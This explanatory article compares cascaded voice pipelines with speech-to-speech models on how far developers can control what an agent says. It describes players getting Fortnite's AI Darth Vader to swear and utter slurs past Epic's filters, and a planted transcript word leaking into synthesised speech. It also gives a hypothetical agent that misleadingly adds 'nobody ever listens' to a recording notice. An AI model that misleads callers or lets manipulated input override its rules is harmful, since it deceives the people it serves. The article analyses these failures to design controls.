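# Control over wording in speech-to-speech models and text-to-speech pipelines

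## Two ways for a machine to hold a spoken conversation

A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation with a person. Restaurants and clinics use voice agents to answer the phone, language-learning companies use them as tutors, and consumers talk to them through apps such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A company that puts a voice agent on its phone line often needs it to say particular words, such as a notice about recording, a correct price or the proper name of a product. How much control the company has over those words depends a good deal on how engineers built the agent.

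Engineers build voice agents in two main ways. A cascaded pipeline, which OpenAI calls a chained pipeline, runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the caller's voice into text, a text model writes an answer, and speech synthesis reads the answer aloud. A speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, without passing finished text to a separate synthesiser. There are also hybrids, such as the half-cascade, in which a model takes in audio directly but answers in text for a synthesiser to read. To see where the designs differ, suppose a caller asks an online shop, "Has my order shipped?"

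### The question in a cascaded pipeline

The caller's microphone delivers the voice as a stream of thousands of numbers per second, which the speech recogniser has to turn into words. *ChipChat* (Likhomanenko, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain built at Apple that does this entirely on a desktop computer. The program takes in sound in 10-millisecond slices and measures how much energy each slice carries in different frequency bands. The recogniser processes sixteen slices at a time and puts out fragments of words as it goes. Its output is a plain string of characters, such as "has my order shipped", without the caller's accent, pitch or hesitation.

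The system also has to work out whether the caller has finished speaking. *Voice agent architecture* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, describes the usual methods. The simplest is voice activity detection, in which a small program detects whether anyone is speaking. After enough silence, the system treats the turn as over. This method cannot distinguish a finished sentence from a pause for thought, so a traveller who says "uh" before naming a destination may get an answer too early. Better detectors use the partial transcript to estimate whether the sentence is complete.

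The transcript then goes to the text model, a large language model like those behind written chatbots, along with the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model's training didn't cover this parcel, so it issues a tool call, a structured request that the shop's software carries out. The order database returns a status and a date, and the model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time: "Yes, it left our warehouse on Thursday."

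The synthesiser's task is to pronounce exactly those words. In ChipChat it produces 40 short frames per second describing the sound, and a last component, the vocoder, expands them into a waveform of 24,000 samples per second. By this point, text has passed between programs twice, as the transcript and as the reply, each time as an ordinary string that the shop's software could store, search or alter.

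In the simplest version of the chain, each program waits for the one before it to finish. Hall estimates that this causes a delay of two to four seconds. Most working systems therefore stream. The recogniser passes on partial transcripts, the text model passes on tokens as it writes them, and the synthesiser starts before the reply is complete. ChipChat's synthesiser waits for only five words. Streaming brings the delay under a second, but makes it harder to read the reply before the caller hears it. For example, when the caller hears "Yes, it left our", the text model may not have written "Thursday" yet.

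### The question in a speech-to-speech model

A speech-to-speech model also works with tokens, but these tokens stand for sound. An encoder cuts the incoming audio into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more numbers from a fixed list, where each number stands for a typical short piece of sound. ChipChat's synthesiser uses similar tokens internally, at 40 frames per second, though other systems use other rates. At ChipChat's rate, a word lasting 0.4 seconds takes up 16 frames, and each frame expands into 600 samples of waveform.

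From large amounts of recorded speech, the network has learned which tokens tend to follow which. To answer the caller it predicts one output token, adds that token to the sequence, and predicts the next. In symbols, it estimates

P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, u, c),

the probability of the next audio token aₜ given the audio tokens it has already produced, the caller's audio u and the context c, which includes the developer's instructions. A decoder turns the resulting tokens into a waveform. The text model in a cascaded pipeline does the same sort of calculation, with written tokens in place of the a's and a transcript in place of u. The difference lies in what each prediction settles. In the chain, a prediction settles a piece of a word, and the synthesiser works out the sound later. In the speech-to-speech model, a prediction settles a sliver of sound, with word, voice, pitch and timing all mixed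 together in it. The design does not require "Yes, it left our warehouse on Thursday" to exist as letters anywhere, although some speech models do generate text along the way.

A speech-to-speech system still needs the order database. OpenAI's Realtime API lets developers' programs use its speech models. Through it, a single model interprets the audio, calls the tool and replies in speech, according to OpenAI's *Voice agents*. Newer systems may pass the lookup to a separate text model and use its result in a spoken reply. In both arrangements, the speech model produces the final wording.

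OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its current voice models, so the account of tokens above follows openly documented designs such as Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. *GPT-Live 1*, a reference page OpenAI provides for developers, lists audio and text as both inputs and outputs. Developers therefore receive text alongside the audio, but no synthesiser reads that text aloud.

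### Taking turns and talking at once

Replacing three programs with one model does not by itself make conversation fluid. Advanced Voice Mode, the speech-to-speech version of ChatGPT's voice feature, still worked in turns, as cascaded pipelines usually do. The model waited for the caller to fall silent before it spoke. It could treat a short pause or background noise as the end of a turn and start talking, a fault OpenAI acknowledged when it replaced the system.

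A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, with no fixed turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, traces the term to telecommunications engineers, who use it for a telephone line as opposed to a walkie-talkie. *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document for OpenAI's full-duplex models, defines them as models that keep listening and responding without waiting for a clear end of turn. Many times a second, the model's output determines whether it talks, stays silent, breaks in or calls a tool. Our caller might say, "Has my order, hang on, I mean the blue jacket, has that shipped?" A silence detector could fire after "hang on", while a full-duplex model can wait through the pause, or make a quiet "mm-hmm" and keep listening.

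That "mm-hmm" is a backchannel, a short sound that a listener makes to show attention without taking a turn to speak. Callers make these sounds too, and older designs handle them badly. ChipChat's recogniser, whose sensitivity developers can adjust, stops the agent's speech when it detects the user speaking, so an "mm-hmm" could cut off an answer halfway. Likhomanenko and colleagues report that Moshi has the reverse problem and keeps talking through an interruption. Backchannels from the agent also carry a small risk, since a "yeah" just after the caller has claimed a refund can sound like agreement.

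### Why developers moved away from the chain

Delay was the most obvious complaint. OpenAI describes the responses of its first, chained voice feature as slow and stilted. Hall puts the delay at under 500 milliseconds for speech-to-speech models and just under a second for a well-made streaming chain, though these are a vendor's planning figures and don't come from a controlled comparison. Apple's measurements suggest that much of the delay came from how engineers had built their chains. An early version of ChipChat took more than four seconds to respond, while the finished version took about 920 milliseconds. More than half of the finished version's time went on a step in which the text model infers the motives and emotions on both sides before it writes a reply, and a simpler chain could omit that step.

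Lost information is harder to repair, because a faster chain still passes on only text. A worried customer and a sarcastic one produce the same four words, and ChipChat's text model has to guess the caller's emotion from the transcript. Mistakes are passed on too. If the recogniser gets one digit of an order number wrong, the text model looks up another customer's parcel and the synthesiser reads out its status in a confident voice. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) adds that each handoff can lose the timing and rhythm of the conversation.

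When a caller interrupts, the chain has to stop all its programs and then reconcile what the text model wrote with what the caller heard. In ChipChat, the audio player reports which words were playing when the caller interrupted, so that the text model can delete the unspoken words from its memory. Developers have to write and maintain the code for this. Tony Stoyanov, the co-founder of a company that handles patients' calls, told OpenAI that switching from a cascaded build to GPT-Live-1 had removed 23,000 lines of code. Speak, a language-learning company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with earlier turn-based systems.

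Both reports come from customers whom OpenAI picked for a product launch, and the comparison at Speak was with turn-based systems, which can include speech-to-speech models. The same caution applies to OpenAI's best-known result, in which human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, because neither system is a chain. The preference is evidence for full duplex and the other improvements in GPT-Live, but it doesn't show how much removing the text stage helps.

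Cascaded systems used to have a fairly clear advantage in accuracy. In 2025, Likhomanenko and colleagues cited several studies in which these systems beat speech-to-speech models at understanding language, and noted signs that the gap grew in long or specialised conversations. Developers have since narrowed the gap by backing speech models with strong text models. When GPT-Live-1 launched in September 2026, paired with OpenAI's text model GPT-6 Astra, it ranked first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer-service tasks.

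Many developers still use the chained pipeline. In February 2026, Hall called the streaming pipeline the standard architecture for production voice agents. The French company Mistral offers a voice-agent kit, presented in *Voxtral 3*, that combines transcription, speech synthesis and tool use. OpenAI still recommends the chained pipeline to developers who want control over each stage.

### From ChatGPT's first voice to GPT-Live-1.1

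OpenAI's products show the change of design most clearly. ChatGPT's first voice mode, released in 2023, used a chain of three models. Advanced Voice Mode followed in 2024, using GPT-4o, a model that handles audio as well as text. In October of that year, OpenAI opened the Realtime API to developers as a public beta. The API left beta in August 2025, when OpenAI also released a new speech-to-speech model, gpt-realtime (*OpenAI Expands Realtime API for Production-Ready Voice Agents*).

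Releases came faster in 2026. GPT-Realtime-2 came out on 7 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* (2026), and its update, GPT-Realtime-2.1, followed on 6 July, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. On 8 July, OpenAI began rolling out the full-duplex GPT-Live models as ChatGPT's default voice. It added GPT-Live-1 to the API on 10 September, charging five cents a minute for the voice layer and billing separately for the text model behind it.

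Google released its own pair of live dialogue models on 15 September. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) called them the company's most advanced in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* that the models can understand and generate speech in 97 languages. They run tool calls in the background while they talk, and fill the wait with phrases such as "let me check that".

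The latest step is GPT-Live-1.1, which reached paying ChatGPT subscribers on 15 October 2026 and developers on 19 November. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) covered the release in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). The new version handles spelled-out letters and digits better than its predecessor and keeps a steadier accent when it switches languages. In the newspaper's example, which closely resembles the online shop call, a customer asks about an order and the agent checks the shipment in the background while it keeps talking.

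During those few seconds the customer hears an acknowledgement, perhaps a remark to fill the wait, and then an answer. The speech model forms each phrase as it produces the sound. With a cascaded pipeline, the shop could have checked the text of the answer against its policy before sending it to the synthesiser, a use that OpenAI suggests for the chained design. Whichever system the shop buys, it needs to know who or what chooses the words its customer will hear, and when anyone else can see them.

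## What it means to control wording, and why a text stage helps

Suppose the online shop gives its agent four instructions. Every call has to open with the sentence "We record calls to train our staff." The agent must never promise a delivery date that the order database doesn't contain. It should sound friendly and keep its answers short. It has to stay quiet while a caller reads out a card number. These instructions require different kinds of control over what the agent says, and a design that guarantees one may not guarantee the others.

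### Four kinds of control

| What the developer wants to fix | The shop's instruction | How to tell whether the agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Open with the recording notice | Compare the words spoken with the words specified |
| Content | Promise no date that the database doesn't contain | Judge what the reply means, whatever its words |
| Manner | Sound friendly and be brief | Ask listeners, or measure length, pace and pitch |
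| Silence and timing | Say nothing while the caller reads out a card number | Check the recording against the clock |

Exact wording is the narrowest of these and requires the agent to say the specified words in order, with nothing added, dropped or paraphrased. Content covers what the agent must and must not say. Manner includes the agent's persona, which is the role and register the developer assigns to it.

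People who test voice agents already measure these things by different methods. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice agents through simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare HR department and an IT help desk. It calculated turn-taking from timestamps, used a language model to judge whether the agent had kept to the company's policies, and used a model that can process audio to check whether the agent had spoken codes, dates and amounts of money correctly. A call passed on accuracy only if it reached the threshold on every accuracy measure, because an average can hide a serious failure on one of them.

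Controlling how a line sounds can also interfere with controlling its wording. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, says in its *Best practices* guide that developers can convey emotion by adding narration to a line, such as "she asked, her voice trembling with sadness". The synthesiser then speaks the line sadly, but it also reads the narration aloud. ElevenLabs tells developers to cut the narration from the recording afterwards, which they can't do on a live phone call.

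### Requests and guarantees

A request is an instruction that the model usually follows, while a guarantee prevents any other words from reaching the listener. The shop makes a request when it writes "always begin with the recording notice" in the system prompt. It gets something close to a guarantee when its own software sends the notice to the synthesiser before the text model has written anything.

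Even a request that the model follows very reliably can fail too often. If the agent gives the notice correctly on 99.5% of calls and the shop takes 2,000 calls a day, ten callers a day hear something else. That rate would be excellent for a friendly tone but might not be good enough for a notice required by law. The shop learns how reliable a request is by counting past calls, and the rate may not hold for a new version of the model or an unusual caller. With a guarantee, an engineer can point to the part of the program that makes the failure impossible.

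In June 2026, OpenAI recommended the chained pipeline to developers who want "deterministic logic between each stage". Deterministic logic always gives the same output for the same input. A text model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce different answers.

No guarantee covers every failure, because the line may drop halfway through the notice or the caller may talk over it. A useful guarantee specifies the failure it excludes, for example "the agent will not replace this sentence with one of its own".

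A text stage mainly helps control exact wording and content. Keeping the agent silent doesn't require text, because in either design the shop's software can cut off the agent's sound while the caller reads out a card number. A text stage helps only partly with manner, since text shows word choice and length but not how the voice sounds.

### The argument from the text checkpoint

A text checkpoint is a point where the complete words exist as text, so that software or a person can inspect or change them before they become sound. The argument for keeping one has four steps:

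1. To guarantee wording, a person or program has to know the words before the listener hears them.
2. A cascaded pipeline has a text checkpoint, where the developer's software can read the words.
3. A pure speech-to-speech model goes from audio to audio and has no such checkpoint.
4. A pure speech-to-speech model therefore offers requests and no guarantees.

Picovoice's *The Future of Voice Agents* argues that profanity filters, programs that check claims, tools that remove personal data and scripted disclosures all operate on text before synthesis. Without that text, developers can only influence how the model generates its speech, which Picovoice calls "a weaker and less verifiable control". Soniox, a speech-recognition company, agrees and adds that developers can read the text in a cascade to see whether the agent misheard, reasoned badly or misspoke. Both companies sell components for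 cascaded pipelines and so benefit from this argument, but OpenAI, which also sells speech-to-speech models, gives similar advice.

Let x be the system's full input: the caller's speech, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. In a cascade, the text model draws a reply y from a probability distribution p(y | x). At the checkpoint, the developer's software can apply a function f that passes the reply on, edits it or replaces it. The synthesiser then reads out f(y). A speech-to-speech model draws the audio a directly from a distribution p(a | x), so the developer has no y to edit or replace.

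The choice of f determines how much control the developer has. If f(y) = y, the reply goes through unchanged. If f always returns the same sentence s, the developer has a template. Templates can have slots, as in "Your order left our warehouse on [date]", with the date copied from the database. A third option is a strict check, where f returns y only if it is on a list of approved replies, and otherwise returns a safe sentence such as "Let me put you through to a colleague."

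Now let S be the set of word sequences that the shop would accept, and w(a) the words that the audio actually contains. The caller can hear unacceptable words only if the text was unacceptable or the synthesiser misread it, so

P(w(a) ∉ S) ≤ P(f(y) ∉ S) + P(w(a) ≠ f(y)).

A template or a strict check brings the first term on the right to zero, but doesn't ensure that the second is zero, because the synthesiser comes after f. For a speech-to-speech model, there is only the left-hand side. The developer can lower it by changing the instructions or training the model further, but has no step at which to force it down.

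The inequality shows that the claim about cascades could fail if the developer chooses an f that lets bad text through, or if the synthesiser speaks words that differ from the text. Streaming adds a difficulty because f may have to act before y is complete.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their team and speak to him over voice chat. He answered in an artificial copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, the late actor who had played the part. Jones's family had consented to the use of his voice. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reported that the character was swearing the same day.

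In one widely shared clip, the streamer LoserFruit asked Vader a question about food that included two swear words. He replied, "Freaking, fucking, such vulgarity does not become you," as Kotaku reported. He delivered the stern rebuke in the right voice and register, but repeated the vulgarity in condemning it.

Fortnite's Darth Vader used two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, rather than a speech-to-speech model, according to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025). Kotaku's summary of Epic's list of frequently asked questions said that Gemini generated the responses and the ElevenLabs model created the audio. Gemini may have processed the players' speech directly, because *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader* reports Epic saying that recordings of their voices went straight to it. That would make Vader a half-cascade, with no transcript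 of what players said. His replies still existed as text before they were voiced, so Epic could in principle have blocked a line at that point.

An Epic representative told Game File that the team had built "system instructions and filters" to prevent responses that broke its rules. A person who looked through the game's code found prohibitions on subjects including romance, politics and negative body image. Epic did not specify in its statement whether the filters examined each finished reply. A filter that reads only the player's words leaves f(y) = y, as does an instruction in the prompt. Checking the text against a simple list of banned words before synthesis would have stopped the reply to LoserFruit.

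Epic said it had immediately released a fix and that the swearing shouldn't happen again. Kotaku then reported that players were still getting Vader to say slurs in other ways. Epic attributed one apparent anti-gay slur to a player's prompt about "carcinogens", which suggests that the model had used a slang word for cigarettes. To block the slur, a word list would have to ban the word in both senses. It also wouldn't catch another of Vader's lines, "Your performance thus far suggests you are adopted", because the words are all ordinary.

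A developer who wants free conversation has to choose between checks with different faults. A template would have stopped Vader from swearing, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the feature, since players wanted him to respond to whatever they said. A check on meaning can leave him free to talk, but it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a text model writes a forbidden promise in one reply out of 200, and a checking model catches 95% of those promises. One reply in 4,000 would still get through with a forbidden promise, so the check makes such promises much rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

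Epic could also stop Vader from speaking to a player without having to understand his words. If a player repeatedly tried to make him break the rules, he would leave the team, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. The game still had to recognise those attempts.

Epic Games has since let people who build their own Fortnite games add conversational characters, and it has kept the text stage. Language models on Epic's servers take in audio and write replies, and a newer ElevenLabs model voices them. Epic also applies safety filters. When a player reports a character, Epic receives a text log of the exchange, which is useful for tracing failures that the text stage didn't prevent.

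### Speaking before the answer is complete

The checkpoint is most useful when the whole reply is available, but a streaming pipeline often starts speaking before the reply is finished. For example, if a caller asks whether a shop takes returns, the model might begin, "Yes, you can send it back free of charge". The check approves those words and the synthesiser speaks them. The model then adds "within the next six months", although the shop allows only 30 days. The software can block the second part, but by then the caller has heard an offer of free returns with no time limit.

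Some rules are easier to enforce than others when a reply is streamed. A ban on particular words works well because software can check each word just before it goes to the synthesiser. A rule about the meaning of the whole answer is harder to enforce because a later clause can reverse an earlier one. A required statement, such as the price of a premium phone line, is between the two. The software can't tell whether the model will include it until the reply is finished, but can add it at the end if it is missing. Templates avoid these problems because all their words exist before the synthesiser starts.

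The obvious remedy is to hold back each sentence, or the whole reply, until the check is done, but this leaves the user waiting in silence. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, cite a streaming cascade that took 755 milliseconds to produce its first sound. Waiting for the system to finish generating a long reply, and then for a second model to judge it, would add noticeably to that delay.

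Negi and colleagues describe a technique for starting even earlier. It predicts when callers are about to finish, so that the text model and the synthesiser can begin work while the caller is still talking. The technique cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds but required 28.4% more speculative computation, some of which is discarded when the prediction is wrong. Starting early need not weaken the checkpoint. It may even leave more time for a check if the software holds the early audio until the caller has stopped, but that extra time is lost if the software plays the audio as soon as it can.

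A cascade makes it possible to check the complete text before it is spoken, but whether a product does so depends on its settings. A shop that buys a cascade because it wants approved answers needs to find out how many words the synthesiser waits for before it starts speaking.

### When the synthesiser changes the words

Even if the shop uses a template and checks the full text before sending it, the caller could still hear the wrong thing. The most common reason is that written text doesn't fully specify how to say it aloud. "St." can be "street" or "saint", and "01/02/2023" can be 2 January or 1 February, depending on the country. A synthesiser has to turn such strings into words, a step called text normalisation. According to ElevenLabs, the model that voiced Darth Vader reads "$1,000,000" as "one thousand thousand dollars", while a larger model from the company reads it correctly. The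 smaller model is still useful in live conversation because its delay is low.

Misreadings can change the meaning as well as sound odd. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (2026) tests seven commercial synthesisers on Chinese news, including sports scores such as "96-91", which a synthesiser may read as a range.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a report on a synthesiser from the Chinese company Alibaba, measures how often synthesisers misread numbers, prices, abbreviations, codes and formulas. The developers tested six synthesisers, including their own, on 1,375 Chinese and English examples. A language model compared a transcript of each recording with a human-written list of acceptable readings. The developers' own synthesiser did best, reading 65.7% of the English examples correctly. It scored 82.8% on money, 61.5% on codes and addresses, and 45.1% on formulas, units and symbols.

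The developers chose those examples because they are hard. On ordinary English sentences, the same synthesiser had a word error rate of 1.54%, or about one or two errors per hundred words. Recordings of human readers scored 2.14% on the same test. A speech recogniser produces the transcripts that are compared with the text, so many of the errors counted at this level are probably the recogniser's. A shop's synthesiser is unlikely to misread "Yes, it left our warehouse on Thursday", but the risk is higher with an order number such as V3.2.1.

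The function f can pass the synthesiser "forty-two dollars and fifty cents" instead of "$42.50". ElevenLabs suggests asking the text model to write numbers out this way, or using a small program to find and replace them. The program is more dependable for a known format, because the text model may not follow the request. *SonoEdit* (2026) points out that synthesisers built on language models tend to produce made-up pronunciations for rare names. For names, developers can supply a pronunciation dictionary. In ElevenLabs' example, the dictionary replaces "Claughton" with "Cloffton" before the text reaches the synthesiser.

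Spelling things out doesn't stop the synthesiser from skipping, repeating or adding words. Many recent synthesisers predict audio tokens one after another, much as a speech-to-speech model does, except that they are given a text to read. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that their output often departs from that text, and that this happens more when the model is uncertain about its next token.

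Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, looked for the fault in several synthesisers that copy a voice from a short sample. They flagged any clip that was suspiciously long for its text. This flagged 2.5% to 4.1% of the clips from Qwen3-TTS, another Alibaba model, depending on how they supplied the voice sample, and 18.5% of those from an older system, XTTS-v2. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are too high, because only a little over half of the 100 flagged clips they listened to contained repeated, missing or invented words.

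A second experiment in the same study is more troubling for anyone who relies on approved text. Qwen3-TTS can take a voice sample along with a transcript of that sample. The researchers changed one word of the transcript and left the sample and the text to be read unchanged. The planted word turned up in the speech in 7% of the resulting clips, most often as the first word. A check on f(y) would not have caught this, because the word came in through a different input. The risk was greatest with short samples, with 65% of clips flagged when the transcript had only three words and under 20% when it had more than eight.

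The length of the text can also affect how accurately a synthesiser reads it. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) gave synthesisers the agent's side of customer-support calls and ran each text ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that starts off the model's random choices). A small version of Qwen3-TTS had an average word error rate of 2.7% on texts under 500 words. On texts of 1,500 words or more, the average was 16.6%, and the worst of the ten runs averaged 35.2%. Most of the increase came from the synthesiser dropping ten or more words in a row or producing 20 or more wrong words in a row. A larger version of the model did worse than the small one on the long texts.

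A voice agent's reply rarely approaches 1,500 words, so the figure for short texts is the relevant one, unless the developer feeds in the whole conversation to keep the voice consistent. Parts of the network track which word the model is reading, and Wang and colleagues wrote software that watches this position, goes back when it jumps or stalls, and generates the passage again. On the longest texts, this reduced the worst-run figure from 35.2% to 3.4%. Other synthesisers avoid some of the problem by working out in advance which stretch of sound belongs to which piece of text. However, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* reports that pushing error rates down harder made the speech less natural and expressive.

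A cascade with a template therefore guarantees the text and makes the speech very likely to match it. A strict guarantee about the sound requires something more, such as a recording that someone has listened to. But the remaining errors differ in kind from those of a model that composes its own answer. A synthesiser might garble the returns policy, but it is unlikely to produce a different policy in fluent English. Average error rates can mislead in both directions. As Bogavelli and colleagues observe, a confirmation code with one wrong character scores almost perfectly on word error rate but is useless to the caller.

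### Does a speech-to-speech model have no checkpoint?

The claim about speech-to-speech models has held up better, if "pure" is taken literally. Bogavelli and colleagues could test a cascade by comparing the agent's audio with the text it was supposed to read. With speech-to-speech models, no intended text is visible outside the model, so they could not check whether the agent had misread it. They had to check instead whether the agent correctly spoke the important details from the caller's turns and the database.

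Many models labelled "speech-to-speech" are not pure in this sense. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, distinguishes models that work in speech tokens throughout from text models with a speech encoder and decoder attached, which do their "thinking" in text. Soniox also makes an exception for speech models built to produce a transcript. Text inside a model is a checkpoint only if the developer can access it in time and the spoken output follows it, which depends on the model.

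A developer can also place controls around a speech model. The shop's software could play a recorded notice before it connects the model, or briefly hold the model's audio and transcribe it before the caller hears it. Both methods meet the first requirement of the argument, that somebody knows the words before they are heard, and neither needs the text to come before the audio. The conclusion that a developer can only request wording therefore applies to words that a speech model generates and sends straight to the listener, not to every product that contains a speech model.

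The cascade's advantage is as much practical as fundamental. Its text arrives early, in a form that ordinary software can search, and replacing a sentence takes one line of code. With a speech-to-speech model, the developer has to build a way to check the wording, which usually adds delay or makes the conversation less fluid.

### Three hard cases

Even with full control of the text, the shop has to decide what to control. Suppose the agent reads the recording notice exactly as written, "We record calls to train our staff," and then adds, "but don't worry, nobody ever listens to them." If the rule applies only to the notice, the agent has obeyed it but still misled the caller about what happens to the recording.

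In a cascade, the shop can make the notice a turn of its own, so that f discards anything the text model wrote after it, including the reassurance. But if the caller then asks who listens to the recordings, the text model will write the answer and may give the same reassurance. The same problem would arise after a flawless recorded notice. A shop that cares about the disclosure needs exact wording for the notice and a content rule for everything the agent says about recordings afterwards, perhaps with a second template for the most likely question.

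In the second case, the shop's approved sentence is "Refunds take up to ten working days," and the agent says, "You'll have your money back within two weeks." This fails a test of exact wording, but the content is correct unless a public holiday falls within those two weeks. Whether the shop should mind depends on why it approved the sentence. If its lawyers chose "working days" with holidays in mind, the paraphrase has removed the part they cared about. If a copywriter chose the phrase for no particular reason, a check that requires the exact string will block a good answer and make the agent sound scripted.

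A check on meaning would allow harmless paraphrases, but it would have to distinguish them from harmful ones. The automated judges used by Bogavelli and colleagues give some idea of how well language models do this sort of task. On four measures, including the spoken accuracy of codes and amounts, the judges' agreement with human linguists ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges scored finished calls, with no caller waiting. That level of agreement is good enough to compare voice agents, but a judge could still make many individual mistakes, for example about whether "two weeks" means the same as "ten working days".

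The last case involves almost no wording. A caller says, "So you're going to refund the delivery charge as well," and while she is still talking the agent murmurs "mm-hmm". It may be only a backchannel, but the caller takes it as a yes. Even in a cascade, a text filter would be unlikely to catch it, because "mm-hmm" would not be on a list of forbidden words. The murmur breaks a content rule only because of when it occurs in the conversation.

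A cascade that waits for its turn seldom runs into this, because it makes no listening sounds unless somebody programs them. In a speech-to-speech model, backchannels can emerge from training without any explicit rule, as Picovoice notes. The shop can ask the model not to make them, either at all or when a caller mentions money, but the model may not comply. The shop's software could also mute the agent whenever the caller is speaking. This would guarantee that the caller hears no backchannels while speaking, but the shop would lose some of the benefit of a full-duplex model.

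The murmur alone doesn't refund anything. In OpenAI's GPT-Live design, the developer's application controls permissions and business records, and OpenAI advises developers to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions. In this call, the caller thinks an action was completed when it wasn't. The shop could have the agent state the outcome plainly before the call ends, using a template filled from the refund record: "I have refunded the jacket. I have not refunded the delivery charge."

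## Text inside speech models, and whether it matches the sound

Many speech-to-speech models generate text as well as sound. Kyutai's Moshi generates it while speaking, Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models pass it from one part of the system to another, and a half-cascade sends it to a separate synthesiser. If the online shop could edit this text before it was spoken, it would regain much of the control that a cascaded pipeline offers. Even if the shop could only read the text, it would have a record of what its agent told each caller, as long as the sound matched the text.

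### Moshi's inner monologue

*Moshi* (Défossez et al., 2024) describes a full-duplex model that works in 80-millisecond steps. At each step, it takes in the latest slice of the caller's audio and predicts one text token and eight audio tokens for its own side of the conversation. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), a later project that builds on Moshi, the text token comes first, and a second network then predicts the audio tokens. Kyutai calls the running text the model's inner monologue.

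*FLM-Audio* (2025) estimates that one second of speech fills 12.5 steps but needs only three or four text tokens. Moshi therefore starts writing a word's text tokens when the word begins in the audio, and fills the remaining steps with a padding token. A special token marks the end of the padding just before the next word. In English conversation, about 65% of the text tokens are padding, and all of them are while Moshi is silent.

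The monologue makes Moshi's answers much more accurate. It raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 62.3% on one set of spoken factual questions, and from 7.3% to 22.8% on a harder set. It adds little computation, because the model predicts 17 tokens per step instead of 16, including eight for the caller's side.

### Does forcing the text force the speech?

Suppose the shop runs Moshi on its own computers and overwrites the text tokens so that they spell out "We record calls to train our staff." Let h stand for everything that both sides have said and written so far. At step t, Moshi draws a text token yₜ and then the audio tokens aₜ, with probability

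P(yₜ, aₜ | h) = P(yₜ | h) · P(aₜ | yₜ, h).

Overwriting the text fixes yₜ, which leaves only the second factor. The audio is still sampled at random, but the sound of the forced word should now be much more likely.

When a model produces text and audio as two streams, the stream that runs ahead determines the content, according to Défossez and colleagues. The text transcribes the audio if the audio leads, and the audio reads out the text if the text leads. They trained a version of their model in which the text leads by two seconds, and used it as a speech synthesiser. The model generates the padding between words freely, so it controls the rhythm of the speech. Whenever it would start a new word, the software inserts the next word of the script instead.

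With this method, a speech recogniser's transcripts contained 4.7 errors per 100 words on short sentences from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read speech, though some of those errors are probably the recogniser's own. A specialised synthesiser scored 1.8 on the same test, but it needed the whole sentence in advance. In this version, the speech therefore mostly follows the forced text, though less reliably than with a good synthesiser.

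In the version of Moshi that holds conversations, Kyutai set the delay between the text and audio streams to zero, so the first text token of a word arrives in the same 80-millisecond step as the word's first sound. If "warehouse" takes two tokens, the model has to start pronouncing it with only the first. During early training, Kyutai also hid the text tokens 30% of the time, which trained the network to continue speech without them. A forced sentence would probably still come out mostly right, but the 4.7% figure doesn't apply to this version.

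Kyutai does report one kind of forcing that works in conversation. If the software inserts the token that marks the end of padding, Moshi starts talking immediately, but the model still chooses the words. The researchers used this to make Moshi answer test questions, and *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) describes the same technique.

Checking wording in the monologue also delays the reply. The monologue's text advances at the pace of speech, so a two-second lead would give the shop's filter only six to eight tokens, or perhaps six words, while the caller waited in silence. FLM-Audio avoids some of this delay by writing each sentence without gaps and then filling the text stream with waiting tokens until the voice catches up. At one token per step, "Yes, it left our warehouse on Thursday" would be complete in about 0.7 seconds, though it takes more than two seconds to say. A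 filter could then stop the agent before it said "Thursday", though not before it said "Yes".

SpeechGPT, an earlier model covered in the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), writes its entire answer as text before it produces any speech. A filter can therefore check the complete text, but Défossez and colleagues note that this approach rules out streaming.

To overwrite tokens, a developer needs access to the running model. Moshi is open source, so anyone who hosts it has that access. OpenAI's commercial services offer nothing similar. *Realtime conversations*, OpenAI's guide to the Realtime API, lists the transcript of the model's speech among the messages that OpenAI's server sends, not those that a developer can send. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* includes a command that gives the model something to say aloud, but warns that the model may paraphrase it.

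### The Thinker and the Talker

Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models separate writing the reply from speaking it more clearly. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) introduced a language model called the Thinker, which takes in text, sound, images and video and writes the reply. A second part, the Talker, turns the reply into audio tokens as the Thinker writes it.

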